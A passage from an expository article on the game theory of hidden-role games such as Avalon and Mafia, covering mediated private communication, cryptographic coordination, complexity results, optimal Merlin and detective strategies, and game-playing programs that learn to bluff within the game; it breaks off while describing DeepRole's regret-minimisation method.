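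Carminati and colleagues prove that if players can talk privately, the good side then does exactly as well as it would if the teams were public from the start and its members could talk in secret without limit. When the good side commits first, the spies also know the passphrase, because it is part of the plan, and they say it along with everyone else.

The theory therefore has to assume this order, but the assumption is pessimistic because real spies may not know the plan or may fail to find the best reply to it. The value is the chance of winning that the good side can guarantee, and the good side may win more often against weaker opponents.

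### How a mark on a card can expose a spy

Even seemingly useless information can act as a shared secret. Carminati and colleagues show this with an election among two good players and one spy. After some discussion, all three vote at once. If nobody gets a majority, the spy wins. Otherwise, the elected player's side wins.

If the two good cards are identical, the good side can win at most 2/3 of the time. The spy claims to be good, like everybody else, and the others can do no better than elect somebody at random.

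Now print a star on one good card and a moon on the other. The two good players announce their symbols in public, and the spy can say whatever he likes:

| The spy's claim | What the table hears | Whom the good players elect |
|---|---|---|
| "Star" | Two stars and one moon | The player who said "moon" |
| "Moon" | One star and two moons | The player who said "star" |
| Anything else | One star and one moon | Either of those two, by prior agreement |

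The good side now always wins, even though the symbols have no function in the game and all the talk is public. The spy knows the plan, but he can't make a claim that both fits a good card and differs from everyone else's. Each good player can work out the other's symbol from her own, which gives them a shared secret that they couldn't arrange themselves.

The ordinary good cards in a typical Avalon deck differ from one another. Players at all levels have a strong convention against exploiting the differences, and Carminati and colleagues treat the cards as identical when they solve the game.

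### Matching pennies with five players

Another of their examples shows how much private talk can help. One of n players is randomly chosen as the spy. All n players, including the spy, then choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the good side wins only if all the choices match. Suppose n is 5 and Dan is the spy.

If everyone knows that Dan is the spy and the other four can secretly agree on a bit, Dan has to guess their bit so that he can choose the other one. He succeeds half the time, so the good side's value is 1/2.

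If nobody knows who the spy is and nobody can talk, the good players should all choose at random. Whatever Dan chooses, the probability that the other four all match him is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16.

Public discussion doesn't improve on this. Dan takes part as if he were good and hears everything the others hear, so any randomness left in their choices is private to each of them. After the discussion, he works out whether the others are more likely to choose all zeros or all ones, and picks the less likely digit. The probability that they all choose that digit is at most 1/16.

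That last argument holds even if everyone knows that Dan is the spy. Knowing their allies doesn't help the other four in this game unless they can secretly agree on a bit. Without a way to do that, they still win only one time in 16.

Private talk raises the value to 1/6. An obvious approach, leaving out one player at random and letting the other four agree on a bit in secret, wins only one time in ten. They leave out the spy one time in five, and he then matches their bit half the time. If they leave out somebody else, the spy knows the bit and ruins the match.

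They can do better if the spy doesn't know whether they have left him out. Suppose they have help from a trusted mediator. The mediator picks at random one of the 12 five-bit strings in which at most one bit differs from the rest. Two of these strings have all bits the same, and ten have one odd bit. The mediator then privately tells each player the bit in that player's position. Good players choose the bit they hear.

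Say Dan hears 0. Six of the 12 strings have a 0 in his position:

| Bits for the other four | Number of strings | If Dan chooses 0 | If Dan chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | Good side wins | Spy wins |
| All 1 | 1 | Spy wins | Good side wins |
| Three 0s and one 1 | 4 | Spy wins | Spy wins |

Whatever Dan does, the good side wins in exactly one of six equally likely cases. With ten of the 12 strings, it wins only if one particular player is the spy and disobeys. Dan can't be sure of winning by always disobeying, because he may be that player, or by always obeying, because the string may be one of the two that single out no one.

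The good side can't do better than 1/6 either. Suppose Dan obeys with probability 1/6 and disobeys otherwise. If the mediator gives everyone the same bit, the good side wins only when Dan obeys, which has probability 1/6. If the mediator gives one player a different bit from the rest, the good side wins only when that player is the spy and disobeys, which has probability 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/6. If two players get a different bit from the rest, the choices never match.

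| Five-player matching pennies | Good side's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Public teams, secret coordination | 1/2 |
| Public teams, no secret coordination | 1/16 |
| Hidden teams, no talk | 1/16 |
| Hidden teams, public talk | 1/16 |
| Hidden teams, public talk, players choose one after another | At least 1/10 |
| Hidden teams, private talk | 1/6 |

In the version where players choose one after another, they can't see earlier choices but can talk between turns. After the first player has chosen, the second player publicly announces a bit, which all the remaining good players use. This helps when the first player is the spy, because he has already chosen and can't react to the announcement, so his bit matches half the time.

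### What a mediator can do

The mediator in matching pennies followed a simple routine, and Carminati and colleagues prove that no plan needs anything more complicated. Suppose a game has a mediator whom everyone knows to be on the good side, and that players can talk in private. The good side then loses nothing by doing the following at every step:

1. Each good player privately tells the mediator what she has observed.
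2. The mediator privately recommends an action to every player, including the spies, since he may not know who they are.
3. Each good player does what the mediator recommends.

Economists call a result of this type a revelation principle. It holds because the mediator can carry out any other plan himself, however many rounds of whispering it involves, by simulating a copy of each player who follows it. When the real Ana reports something, he passes it to the simulated Ana. The simulated players exchange all the messages the plan requires, and when the simulated Ana chooses a move, the mediator recommends it to the real one. The good players end up making the same moves as under the original plan.

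The routine gives a spy no new opportunities. He can mislead the mediator by reporting a false observation, but under the original plan, which he also knew, he could already have acted like a good player who had really made that observation.

Good players need no reward for honest reports because they share the mediator's goal, but such a shared goal is unusual. In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study self-interested players, such as competing firms that set prices, who need a reason both to report truthfully and to follow the mediator's advice. No mediator can change what the firms do if their secrets are their costs. If their secrets are about demand, a mediator can help only when the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Public talk needs even stronger conditions.

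Carminati and colleagues prove that the two theories give the same result when there is only one spy. The good side's value with private talk equals its value in its best communication equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game with a mediator added. This is no longer true with two or more spies, because a Nash equilibrium doesn't account for spies changing their strategies together.

### From many players to two

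Once the good players are following the routine, they have no decisions left to make. If a single adversary controls the spies, only two parties still make choices, and the hidden-role game becomes a two-player zero-sum game. Each step of the original game turns into three:

1. The adversary decides what each spy reports to the mediator.
2. The mediator decides what to recommend to each player.
3. The adversary sees the recommendations to the spies and decides what they actually do.

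When choosing a lie, the adversary only needs to consider reports that could have come from a good player. If Dan reported something that no good player could have observed, the mediator would know he was a spy.

This keeps the new game to a manageable size. If the original game has H possible positions (counting each sequence of moves separately) and at most k spies, the new one has at most H^(k+1). A game with 1,000 positions and two spies could therefore grow to a billion positions. For a fixed number of spies, this limit is a polynomial in H, so it grows far more slowly than an exponential function would. Standard methods can then solve the game, such as linear programming or counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself many times and shifts towards the moves that would have done better. Carminati and colleagues found exact values this way for several versions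 of Avalon with five and six players.

In some games between known teams that can't communicate, the value is irrational even though all the payoffs and probabilities are fractions. The reduction rules this out for hidden-role games with private talk and a single adversary who controls fewer than half the players. It also removes the need to search through the endless ways players might talk to each other.

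### Doing without the mediator

Most games have no trusted mediator, but the players can simulate one by exchanging private messages if fewer than half of them are spies. They use secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let a group compute a result from everyone's private inputs without revealing those inputs.

One ingredient is secret sharing. Suppose five players want to store the number 7 so that no two of them can find out what it is but any three can recover it. They can use the curve 7 + 3x + 2x², whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and give each player one later point:

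| Player | Ana | Ben | Clara | Dan | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Value | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so three players can calculate its value at 0. Curves with many different values at 0 pass through any two points. (Real systems calculate with remainders, which makes sure that two points give no information at all, and they add checks to catch players who submit false points.)

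Carminati and colleagues split the mediator's memory into pieces held by the players. At each step, everyone enters their piece and their latest observation into a joint calculation, which produces the mediator's recommendations and a new memory. Each player receives only their own recommendation and a piece of the new memory. Two spies among five players can lie about their own observations, as they could to a real mediator, but they can't read the memory or stop the calculation, except with a tiny probability. Raising a security setting λ by one halves the bound on the remaining error, while the work grows only polynomially.

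This gets around the problem that allies who haven't met can't share a code. The good players still don't know who the spies are, but they know there are at most two, so they can keep the secret from every possible pair of players, including the actual spies. If three of the five players were spies, they could read the memory themselves.

People are unlikely to play Avalon this way. Carminati and colleagues expect optimal play to look more like a cryptographic protocol than like conversation. *A Moderatorless Protocol for WEREWOLF* (2026) describes a related method that needs no computer, in which players use role cards and shared physical objects instead of a moderator and send no private messages. The protocol replaces only the person who administers the rules, whereas the mediator in the theory also works out what the good side should do.

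### How hard the best strategy is to find

The efficient method requires that players can talk privately, that a single adversary controls all the spies, and that spies make up less than half of the players. Carminati and colleagues examined what happens without these conditions. In their results, summarised below, the number of players is fixed and the game's size varies.

| The spies | No talk | Public talk only | Private talk |
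|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary controls them, and they are fewer than half | NP-complete | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| One adversary controls them, and they may be half or more | NP-complete | NP-hard | Unknown |
| They decide separately, and they are fewer than half | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | coNP-hard |
| They decide separately, and they may be half or more | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | coNP-hard |

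An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", and coNP those for which it can quickly check a proof of "no". Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a plan that works against every reply?" A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for any problem that is hard for one of these classes, and most computer scientists think none exists.

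The NP-hardness result for public talk comes from a game with two good players and one enemy. The players have a map of points, some of them joined by lines. Each good player receives a random point and then chooses 0 or 1. They score if their points are joined and their bits differ, but lose many points if they have the same point and choose different bits. The enemy tries to guess both points, and a correct guess lowers the good players' score so much that any public hint does more harm than good. They must therefore agree beforehand on a bit for every point and then keep quiet. The best assignment gives different bits to the ends of as many lines as possible. Finding it is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

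The difficulty in this game arises because the good players can't share information without also giving it to the enemy. Hidden roles don't contribute to it, since all three players know the teams.

When players can talk privately and the spies decide separately, the spies are the ones who face the puzzle. In one construction, a mediator privately gives each of the other players a point, and the good players can expose any other player who sends a message. The two spies must therefore choose their bits without consulting each other. To know how well its plan will do, the good side must calculate the most damage the spies can cause, which is again the maximum-cut problem. The spies may start with identical information, but private messages from the mediator can give them different information later.

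These results concern the worst cases, and individual games can be easy. Matching pennies with public talk takes only a few lines to solve.

Games between known teams are also hard to solve. Carminati and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding the best guaranteed strategy is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if both teams have several members who can't share a secret source of randomness. The problem is still at least NP-hard if they can, although their new algorithm is fast when teammates' private information differs only slightly. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding any Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, is also hard for a class of games with two players on each side.

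### The price of hidden roles

How much does the good side lose by not knowing who its members are? Carminati and colleagues define the price of hidden roles as

price = (value when everyone knows the teams) / (value when the teams are hidden)

They consider games in which the good players are always a majority and would be certain to win if everyone knew the teams. If p is the probability of the likeliest team assignment, the highest possible price is 1/p. (The formula printed in their theorem leaves out the reciprocal, but the proof and the corollary both give 1/p.)

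The price of hidden roles can't be higher than this because the good players can always act as if the most likely team assignment were the true one. They are right with probability p, and then they play as well as if the teams were public.

It can be this high in a game where every player must name the full list of teams and the good side wins only if all its members name the right one. Even a mediator can do no better than tell everyone to name the most likely list, because spies can avoid revealing anything by claiming to be good.

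If there are k spies among n players and every assignment is equally likely, 1/p is the number of ways to choose the spies, "n choose k", or n!/(k!(n − k)!). It is 5 for one spy among five players, 10 for two spies among five and 15 for two among six. In most games the price is lower than 1/p. In the five-player game without Merlin, the resistance has a 3 in 10 chance of winning, so the price is about 3.3, compared with a 1/p of 10.

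Being unable to coordinate in secret can hurt a team far more than having the teams hidden. Carminati and colleagues point out that in games between known teams, this loss has no upper limit, even with two players against one. Matching pennies illustrates the difference, although the theorem doesn't cover it because the good side can lose even when the teams are public. With ten players, the good side's value is 1/2 if the teams are public and it can coordinate in secret. Hiding the teams while allowing private talk reduces this to 1/11, a factor of 5.5. Keeping the teams public but preventing secret coordination reduces it to 1/512, a factor of 256.

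### How much depends on the assumptions

The distinction between public and private talk depends on what the spies can compute. Carminati and colleagues assume that the spies have unlimited computing power and so can break any public-key code. If they can't, the good players can turn public announcements into private channels, and their chance of winning five-player matching pennies rises from 1/16 to 1/6 even though the rules stay the same. The researchers defend their assumption partly on the grounds that it may be closer to how people play, since the best plan may be one that people could carry out if codes are useless.

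It is safer to assume that a single adversary controls all the spies than that they decide separately. Central control can only hurt the good side, so the good side's value under this assumption is a guaranteed minimum against separate spies. In Avalon with five or six players, the assumption makes no difference if the spies know each other's roles, because the mediator can dictate every mission team and the spies then have no information they need to share. In other games, separate spies might want to consult each other privately, but everyone would see that a message had passed between them. This would expose them if the good players write only to the mediator.

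The theory does not cover games with blind spies, who don't know their own teammates. If neither side knows its members, whichever side commits to a strategy second could use a passphrase to find them, so the passphrase argument no longer determines who should commit first. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether a definition could treat the two sides equally. They also don't cover anonymous messages, which would let players pass on information without revealing who sent it.

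The most important gap for ordinary players is public talk, since that is usually the only kind they have. No one has found a counterpart to the mediator's routine that would fix what a public discussion should look like. The good side can choose any number of rounds and messages, and without a limit on how much talk could be useful, it isn't clear that a computer could find the value in finite time. Carminati's doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Learning in Team Games* (2025), reworks the proof of the revelation principle but leaves the table of results unchanged, including the unknown entry for private talk when spies may be half or more of the players.

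Researchers have made more progress on individual games. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2006) gives an optimal strategy for that game and shows that the information detectives collect dramatically affects the game. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) gives a strategy that improves the werewolves' chances when the villagers have no prophet (a villager with special knowledge). For games with a prophet, Wang adds a rule and looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players respond as well as they can given beliefs they update by Bayes' rule.

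*Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) measures the effect of talk in Mafia without solving the game. It compares different ways of organising the discussion among players with the same roles, in groups of 8 to 100 language-model players. The common scale is an exact calculation of what would happen if nobody had any information. The results apply to those particular players, who may fall far short of the best that a team could do in public.

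## How can one informed player guide a team without being found out?

Whenever Ana visibly acts on what she knows as Merlin, she gives the Assassin a reason to name her at the end. Carminati and colleagues calculated exactly how well the resistance can do in this position when both sides play optimally.

| Special characters in play | Chance of passing three missions | Chance that the spies then guess Merlin | Chance of winning, five players | Chance of winning, six players |
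|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | No guess | 3/10 = 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 1.000 | 0.333 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 0.669 | 0.387 | 731/1782 ≈ 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 0.500 | 0.444 | 5/18 ≈ 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 0.905 | 0.383 | 67/120 ≈ 0.558 | Too large to solve |

The second and third columns are for five players. The resistance has to pass three missions and then survive the guess, so its chance of winning is the second column multiplied by one minus the third. With Merlin and one Mordred, for example, that chance is 0.669 × 0.613, or 0.410.

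These values assume that players can send each other private messages, which people at an ordinary table can't do. For the games with Merlin, the values are therefore an upper limit on what the resistance can guarantee when all talk is public. A real group may win more often than these values if the spies make mistakes.

### Without Merlin: three tries at ten teams

Johansson gives a short proof of the 0.3 value in *Optimal Strategies for The Resistance*. The resistance picks two players to trust, say Ana and Ben, and sends them on every mission, adding Clara, then Dan, then Eva on the three-player missions. Three of the ten possible pairs contain no spy, so the resistance has trusted the right people with probability 3/10. In that case, both two-player missions succeed, and so does at least one of the three-player missions.

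The spies can hold the resistance to a 3/10 chance of winning by letting the small missions succeed and sabotaging every large mission they are on. Until their first sabotage, they propose and vote exactly as loyal players would. The resistance then has three large missions in which to find the only one of the ten possible teams of three that has no spy. A failed mission rules out that team but gives no information about which of the other nine is free of spies.

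This plan needs no talk, private or public. Because the deal is random, the group can agree beforehand to trust whoever sits in the first two seats. A spy who becomes leader can propose a different team, but the three loyal players will vote it down, and after at most two spies a loyal player becomes leader.

Johansson adds that the resistance wins much more often than this in practice, both in his own experience and in published games between computer players. He attributes this to spies failing to act like everybody else.

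### With Merlin: a list that nobody signed

Ana now has the Merlin card. For simplicity, we assume that the group has the trusted mediator from Carminati and colleagues' theory, or simulates one with private messages. Ana privately tells the mediator which three players are good. Dan and Eva can each pretend to be Merlin and submit a false list, so the mediator has at most three lists, one of which is correct.

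The mediator puts the lists in random order and starts by sending out the players named on the first list. For a two-player mission, he picks two of those names. When a mission fails, he discards that list and moves on to the next. At most two lists are false, so at most two missions fail, and the resistance always gets its three successes.

The Assassin has now seen the resistance act on Merlin's knowledge, but he can't tell who supplied it. The successful team consists of Ana, Ben and Clara, and nothing about it identifies Ana as Merlin. The other lists came from the spies, so the spies learn nothing when those lists fail. They have a one-in-three chance of guessing Merlin correctly. No plan can give the resistance more than a 2/3 chance of winning, because the spies can always guess at random.

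Merlin's knowledge is so valuable here because he can pass it on secretly, which he can't do when all talk is public. If Ana ignores her card, the group can still follow the plan for the game without Merlin. That plan passes three missions 3/10 of the time, and the evil team must then guess blindly who Merlin is, so the good team wins with probability 0.2. The best guarantee with public talk is therefore between 0.2 and 0.667, but Carminati and colleagues don't calculate its exact value.

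### Whispers, ciphers and shuffled paper

Players had worked out versions of this plan before the general theory existed. The earliest appears in *If players are able to discuss strategy before playing Avalon* (2014), a question on a board-game forum. In one answer, the players set up encryption keys in public, and then everyone sends everyone else a coded message. Merlin sends his list to the good players and tells the spies that he isn't Merlin. Ordinary good players tell everyone that they aren't Merlin. The good players then read out the lists they received without saying who sent them. Because a list is longer than a denial, the players have to pad their messages to the same length.

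Other users objected that this broke the rules, or at least the spirit, of the game, and one doubted that many people would want to do a key exchange by hand before playing. The user who posted the answer agreed that the scheme would fail if Mordred were in play, since Merlin's list would then be incomplete.

In *Mechanically Solving Avalon*, a post on a developer's blog, Ben (2017) replaces the ciphers with slips of paper. Merlin writes down the names of the good players, the other good players write gibberish, and the spies write what they like. Somebody shuffles the slips, and the group follows each readable list until it fails. This achieves the full 2/3 without private messages, but it needs an anonymous way to communicate, which Avalon's rules don't provide.

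The method also works with six players, of whom only two are spies. With seven or more players there are three spies, who can write three false lists and so may fail three missions. The blog post suggests some ways to discard lists sooner. For example, if a mission fails, every list that includes everyone on that mission must be false. The forum answer argues that contradictions between the lists always give the good side enough information in a seven-player game, but it doesn't prove this.

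Christiano's *Solving avalon with whispering* (2018) analysed a game in which any two players can talk without the others noticing. In Carminati and colleagues' model, by contrast, everyone can see when a private message is sent. Christiano calculated the game's values by hand for five and six players, both with no special characters and with Merlin as the only one. Carminati and colleagues obtained the same four values by computer, which is good evidence that both sets of results are correct.

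Christiano also simplified the game by assuming that the two smallest missions always succeed. According to Carminati and colleagues, this is correct without Merlin, or if the resistance's plan never reveals anything about Merlin, as in Christiano's analysis. It is not correct in general, because the argument for it assumes that the spies see every team the resistance would have proposed, including those it no longer needs once it has three successes. A resistance whose proposals could expose Merlin wants to show as few teams as it can. In six-player games with Mordred, skipping the two smallest missions slightly changes the game's value.

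In a second post, *Simplifying avalon* (2018), Christiano described a correct simplification for six players, which Carminati and colleagues later proved. They also proved that five players can skip both two-player missions after all. The resistance chooses three teams of three in advance and tests them in order, sending two members of the current team on each small mission. A spy who sabotages a small mission only makes the resistance move on to its next team sooner, and he learns no more than he would have by waiting. The game then reduces to three large missions, and the resistance has to pass one of them.

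### Why gaps in Merlin's knowledge give him away

Suppose Eva is Mordred, so Ana sees only that Dan is a spy. She can no longer name the clean team, but she knows it consists of her and two of Ben, Clara and Eva, which leaves three possibilities. The resistance could test all three in random order and be sure to pass a mission. But Ana is on all three teams, which could give her away.

| When the clean team comes up | Chance | What the spies have seen | Chance that they guess Merlin |
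|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | Ana, Ben and Clara on one mission together | 1/3 |
| Second | 1/3 | Ana and one other good player on both missions | 1/2 |
| Third | 1/3 | Only Ana on all three missions | 1 |

Even if the spies never lie to the mediator, the resistance wins with this plan only (2/3 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 7/18 of the time, or about 38.9%. The resistance always passes its missions, but the spies correctly guess who Merlin is in 11 of every 18 games.

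When Merlin sees both spies, he knows who all three good players are and can favor them equally. When he sees only one spy, he is surest of himself, so a team that relies on his knowledge will keep choosing him, and each failed mission makes this pattern easier to spot.

The best plan gets 0.410 by using Merlin's knowledge less fully. It passes three missions only 67% of the time, but the spies then guess Merlin in 39% of cases, not much above the 33% expected from blind guessing. Carminati and colleagues don't describe this plan in words. They say it mixes many different choices and is hard to explain, and they expect most such strategies to be "inscrutable to humans".

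Adding Percival and Morgana raises the chance of passing three missions to 90%, while the risk to Merlin hardly changes. Percival can't tell Merlin from Morgana, but if he and Merlin both report and no spy lies, the mediator can identify Merlin, Percival and Morgana. That leaves two players in doubt and only two possible teams. The spies can lie, however, and Morgana makes lying easier, which is presumably why the resistance still fails one time in ten.

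### The game with two Mordreds, worked in full

If both spies are hidden from Merlin, Ana knows no more than Ben or Clara. The value is then 5/18, or about 0.278, higher than the 0.2 one might expect from multiplying the chance of passing three missions without Merlin by the chance of surviving a blind guess. Carminati and colleagues explain this case in detail because its solution is the simplest of the new ones they found.

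As before, the two-player missions don't matter, and the resistance has to pass one of three large missions. Each player privately tells the mediator whether she is Merlin, and the mediator's plan depends on how many players claim to be Merlin.

Suppose only Ana reports that she is Merlin. She must be telling the truth, because the real Merlin always reports. The clean team therefore consists of Ana and two of the other four players, which leaves six possibilities instead of ten. The mediator picks one more player at random, say Ben, and sends Ana and Ben on all three missions, each time with a different third player.

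| Outcome | Chance | Chance that the spies guess Merlin | Contribution to the resistance's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mission succeeds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9 |
| Second mission succeeds | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| Third mission succeeds | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| All three fail | 1/2 | No guess | 0 |

The total is 5/18. If the second or third mission is the one that succeeds, the spies know that Merlin is either Ana or Ben, because those two have been on every mission. Ben serves as a decoy, and the spies have seen nothing that distinguishes him from Ana.

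If one spy also claims to be Merlin, exactly one of the two claimants is good, and so are two of the other three players. That again makes six possible teams. Call the claimants A and B and the others C, D and E, with the letters assigned at random. The mediator sends A, C and D, then B, C and E, then A, D and E. Half the time, one of these teams is clean. If the clean team comes first, the spies can't rule out any of the three good players. If it comes second or third, they can again rule out one. The resistance therefore still wins 5/18 of the time.

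If both spies claim to be Merlin, the two players who made no claim are certainly good. The mediator could send them on every mission with a different claimant each time, and one of the missions would have to succeed. But unless the first mission succeeded, the spies would notice that one good player had joined only at the end and identify that player as Merlin. The plan would therefore win only 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of games. The mediator does better by picking one of the two trusted players at random and treating that player as the only claimant. The resistance then passes a mission only half the time, but it wins at least 5/18 of its games.

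To show that 5/18 is also the most the resistance can get, one needs a strategy for the spies that holds it to that figure. They make no false claims, sabotage every large mission they are on, and guess as follows:

1. If the first mission succeeds, they name any of its three members at random.
2. If the second succeeds, they choose at random among its members who were also on the first.
3. If the third succeeds, they choose among its members who were also on the second, and anyone who was on the first as well is twice as likely to be chosen.

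The resistance's chance of winning then depends on which missions Merlin joins:

| Merlin's missions | Resistance's highest chance of winning |
|---|---|
| All three | 5/18 |
| First and third | 5/18 |
| Second and third | 5/18 |
| First and second | 7/36 |
| Only one | 1/6 |

For example, suppose Merlin goes on all three missions. A first mission that succeeds contributes at most 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9. Under these rules, his risks of being named after the second and third missions add up to at least 1, so those two missions together contribute at most 1/6. The total is therefore at most 5/18.

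(Carminati and colleagues print a slightly different third rule, which also considers players who were on the first and third missions but not the second. Against that rule, the resistance could win 7/24 of the time, or 0.292, by deliberately leaving Merlin off the first mission. The narrower rule removes this advantage and agrees with the value from their exact computation.)

A Merlin who knows nothing is still worth more than no Merlin, because his card differs from the other good cards, which lets the mediator identify one player to trust. This works like the star and the moon in the election example. Starting from one trusted player raises the chance of passing a mission from 3/10 to 1/2. But the spies want to find this same player, and their chance of guessing him rises from 1/3 to 4/9.

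### The detective in Mafia

Mafia also has an informed player on the uninformed side. The version that Braverman, Etesami and Mossel analyse in *Mafia* has R residents, M of whom are mafiosi who know each other. Every day the residents vote to eliminate one player, whose identity then becomes public. Every night the mafiosi eliminate a citizen, and the detective, if there is one, secretly learns whether a player of his choice is a mafioso. The citizens win if they eliminate all the mafiosi.

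Unlike Merlin, a detective starts out knowing nothing and learns more the longer he survives, and his side doesn't lose the game when he is exposed. He has to decide when to speak and to whom.

Without a detective, the citizens can do no better than eliminate somebody at random. To make the choice random, all players announce a number at the same moment, so that the mafiosi can't hear the other numbers first and steer the result towards a citizen. The players add the numbers, divide by the number of living players and use the remainder to pick the victim. A single honest player is enough to make the result random. The mafiosi lose nothing by playing along, since they take over as soon as they are in the majority.

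The two sides are then evenly matched when the number of mafiosi is proportional to √R. The reason is that the quantity

M(M − 1)/R

stays the same on average from one day to the next. A day and a night remove two players, which makes R smaller and pushes the quantity up. The chance of eliminating a mafioso pushes it down by just as much. Near the end of the game, when few players are left, the quantity is large if the mafiosi are winning and close to zero if they are losing. What matters is therefore whether it was large or small at the start, and it is around 1 when M is around √R. In simulations, the sides had equal chances at about 0.643√R mafiosi, which means that 64 mafiosi are a match for 9,936 citizens.

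*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) points out that the main theorem of Braverman and his co-authors can't hold under the exact conditions they state. But its nearly tight bounds on the winning probability confirm their conclusion. It also proves their conjecture about games with a different mix of days and nights. If a fraction f of the rounds are days, the sides are evenly matched at around R^f mafiosi.

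Adding one detective means that the mafiosi need to be a fixed share of the population to have a real chance, however large the population R is. The detective can't give the citizens this advantage by naming mafiosi, because he can't find enough of them. Even if he is lucky enough to live for about R/4 rounds, he will have checked only roughly half of the mafiosi, and the other half can still beat the citizens once he is dead.

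It is more useful for him to tell citizens about each other. The strategy in *Mafia* has three stages:

1. The detective keeps quiet and checks players at random for √η × R rounds, where η is the mafia's share of the population. Meanwhile, the citizens eliminate players at random.
2. He makes a list of the living citizens he has identified and sends it privately to everyone on it. He then asks the residents to eliminate him. His death reveals that he was the detective, so the people on the list know that it is genuine.
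3. Each day, the highest-ranked survivor on the list picks a random player who isn't on it and privately tells the others. They all vote for that player in a secret ballot, in which citizens who aren't on the list abstain. Everyone then votes openly to eliminate the winner of the ballot.

A mafioso gains nothing by claiming to be the detective, because the residents eliminate everyone who makes that claim.

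In a game with 10,000 residents, 100 of them mafiosi, the mafia would be the favourite if there were no detective. If there is one, he should keep quiet for 1,000 rounds, which he has about an 80% chance of surviving. By then he can expect to have a list of nearly 800 living citizens, against at most 100 mafiosi. From then on, according to a bound in the paper, the citizens lose at most about a quarter of the time. The smaller the mafia's share, the sooner he should speak. If only one resident in 10,000 were a mafioso, he would need to wait only a hundredth as many rounds as there are residents.

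The listed citizens know each other, and the mafiosi don't know who they are, which is the position allies in a hidden-role game would most like to be in. The secret ballot keeps them hidden, because in an open vote the mafiosi could see who was following the list and eliminate those players at night. The detective's death also confirms the detective's role to them, while Avalon has no way to verify Merlin's role before the game ends.

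This strategy, like the Avalon values, depends on private messages. Without them, the detective has to wait until he has identified more than half of the living players as citizens. He then publishes the list and has himself eliminated as proof. The mafiosi can read the list too, but the people on it are a majority and can vote out everyone else.

The wait makes this much riskier. In the proof, the detective has to survive until only a ninth of the residents are left. If fewer than one resident in 72 is a mafioso, he succeeds with probability greater than 1/108, a very cautious lower bound. With private messages, the citizens' chance of winning approaches certainty as the mafia's share shrinks, but here it doesn't. Even around √R mafiosi have a real chance of winning, because they may happen to kill the detective before he has told anyone what he knows. Braverman and his co-authors leave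 open whether a cleverer public strategy could remove this weakness.

Naming the mafiosi becomes practical when there are many detectives. The residents divide themselves into groups, and each detective picks a group at random and checks everyone in it. The detectives who survive long enough to finish then name the mafiosi in their groups and have themselves eliminated to prove it. With enough detectives, the citizens almost always win, even when nearly half of the population is mafia.

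## How does an agent recognise allies it has never played with?

The best plans for Avalon and Mafia assume that the good players agreed on them before the deal. A program that joins four strangers on a website has no such agreement, so it has to work out who is on its side from their proposals, votes and missions, and then cooperate with people who may play quite differently from it. DeepRole, from 2019, was the first program to play the full five-player game of Avalon well. Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of its creators, told MIT News that Avalon has "an additional discovery phase of finding whom to cooperate with".

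### Tree search for The Resistance

*Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty* (Whitehouse, 2014) describes an earlier program that played *The Resistance*, which has no Merlin. Whitehouse developed it with his supervisors, Peter Cowling and Edward Powley. Monte Carlo tree search picks a move by simulating thousands of ways the game could continue, increasingly favouring moves that have done well so far. Because the program doesn't know everybody's role, it starts each simulation by picking a possible pair of spies. It keeps a separate tree for each role a player might have, since spies and loyal players want different things.

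The program also uses these trees to interpret other players' moves. Suppose Dan proposes a team of himself and Eva. If Dan was a spy in most of the simulations that contained this proposal, the program raises its probability that he is one. In effect, it infers Dan's role by assuming he plays as it would.

A basic search of this kind gives a spy no reason to hide his role. Every simulation uses the searching player's true role, so the simulated opponents learn to respond as if they knew it. Whitehouse therefore added simulations in which the searching spy has other roles that his opponents can't rule out. In one version, the spy also considers the moves that are nearly as good as his best one, and picks the one that the program would choose most often across all these roles.

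Whitehouse ran 1,000 five-player games for each pairing:

| How the spies search | How the resistance judges possible spy pairs | Games won by the spies |
|---|---|---|
| True role only | All equally likely | 71.7% |
| True role only | Learns from moves | 5.3% |
| Other possible roles too (three versions) | Learns from moves | 9.0% to 11.9% |
| Other possible roles too, with the bluffing rule | Learns from moves | 37.0% |

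The spies in the last two rows had twice as many simulations per move as everyone else. In a further test, Whitehouse gave all players equal numbers of simulations. When those numbers were very large, one version without the bluffing rule overtook the version with it, so bluffing can emerge from search alone. However, a million simulations took about ten seconds and a gigabyte of memory per decision.

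All the players in these games used much the same search, which made the spies' moves unusually easy to interpret. The drop from 71.7% to 5.3% shows how much a player can learn from the moves of a near-copy of itself, but it might learn much less from a stranger's moves.

### How DeepRole chooses a move

Serrino and colleagues based DeepRole on counterfactual regret minimisation, which works as follows:

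1. Every legal move in every situation starts with the same probability.
2. The program calculates how well each move would do against the other players' current strategies, and subtracts how well the player's current mixture of moves does. The difference is the player's regret about not having chosen that move.
3. It adds the regret to a running total for the move. Totals that fall below zero go back to zero.
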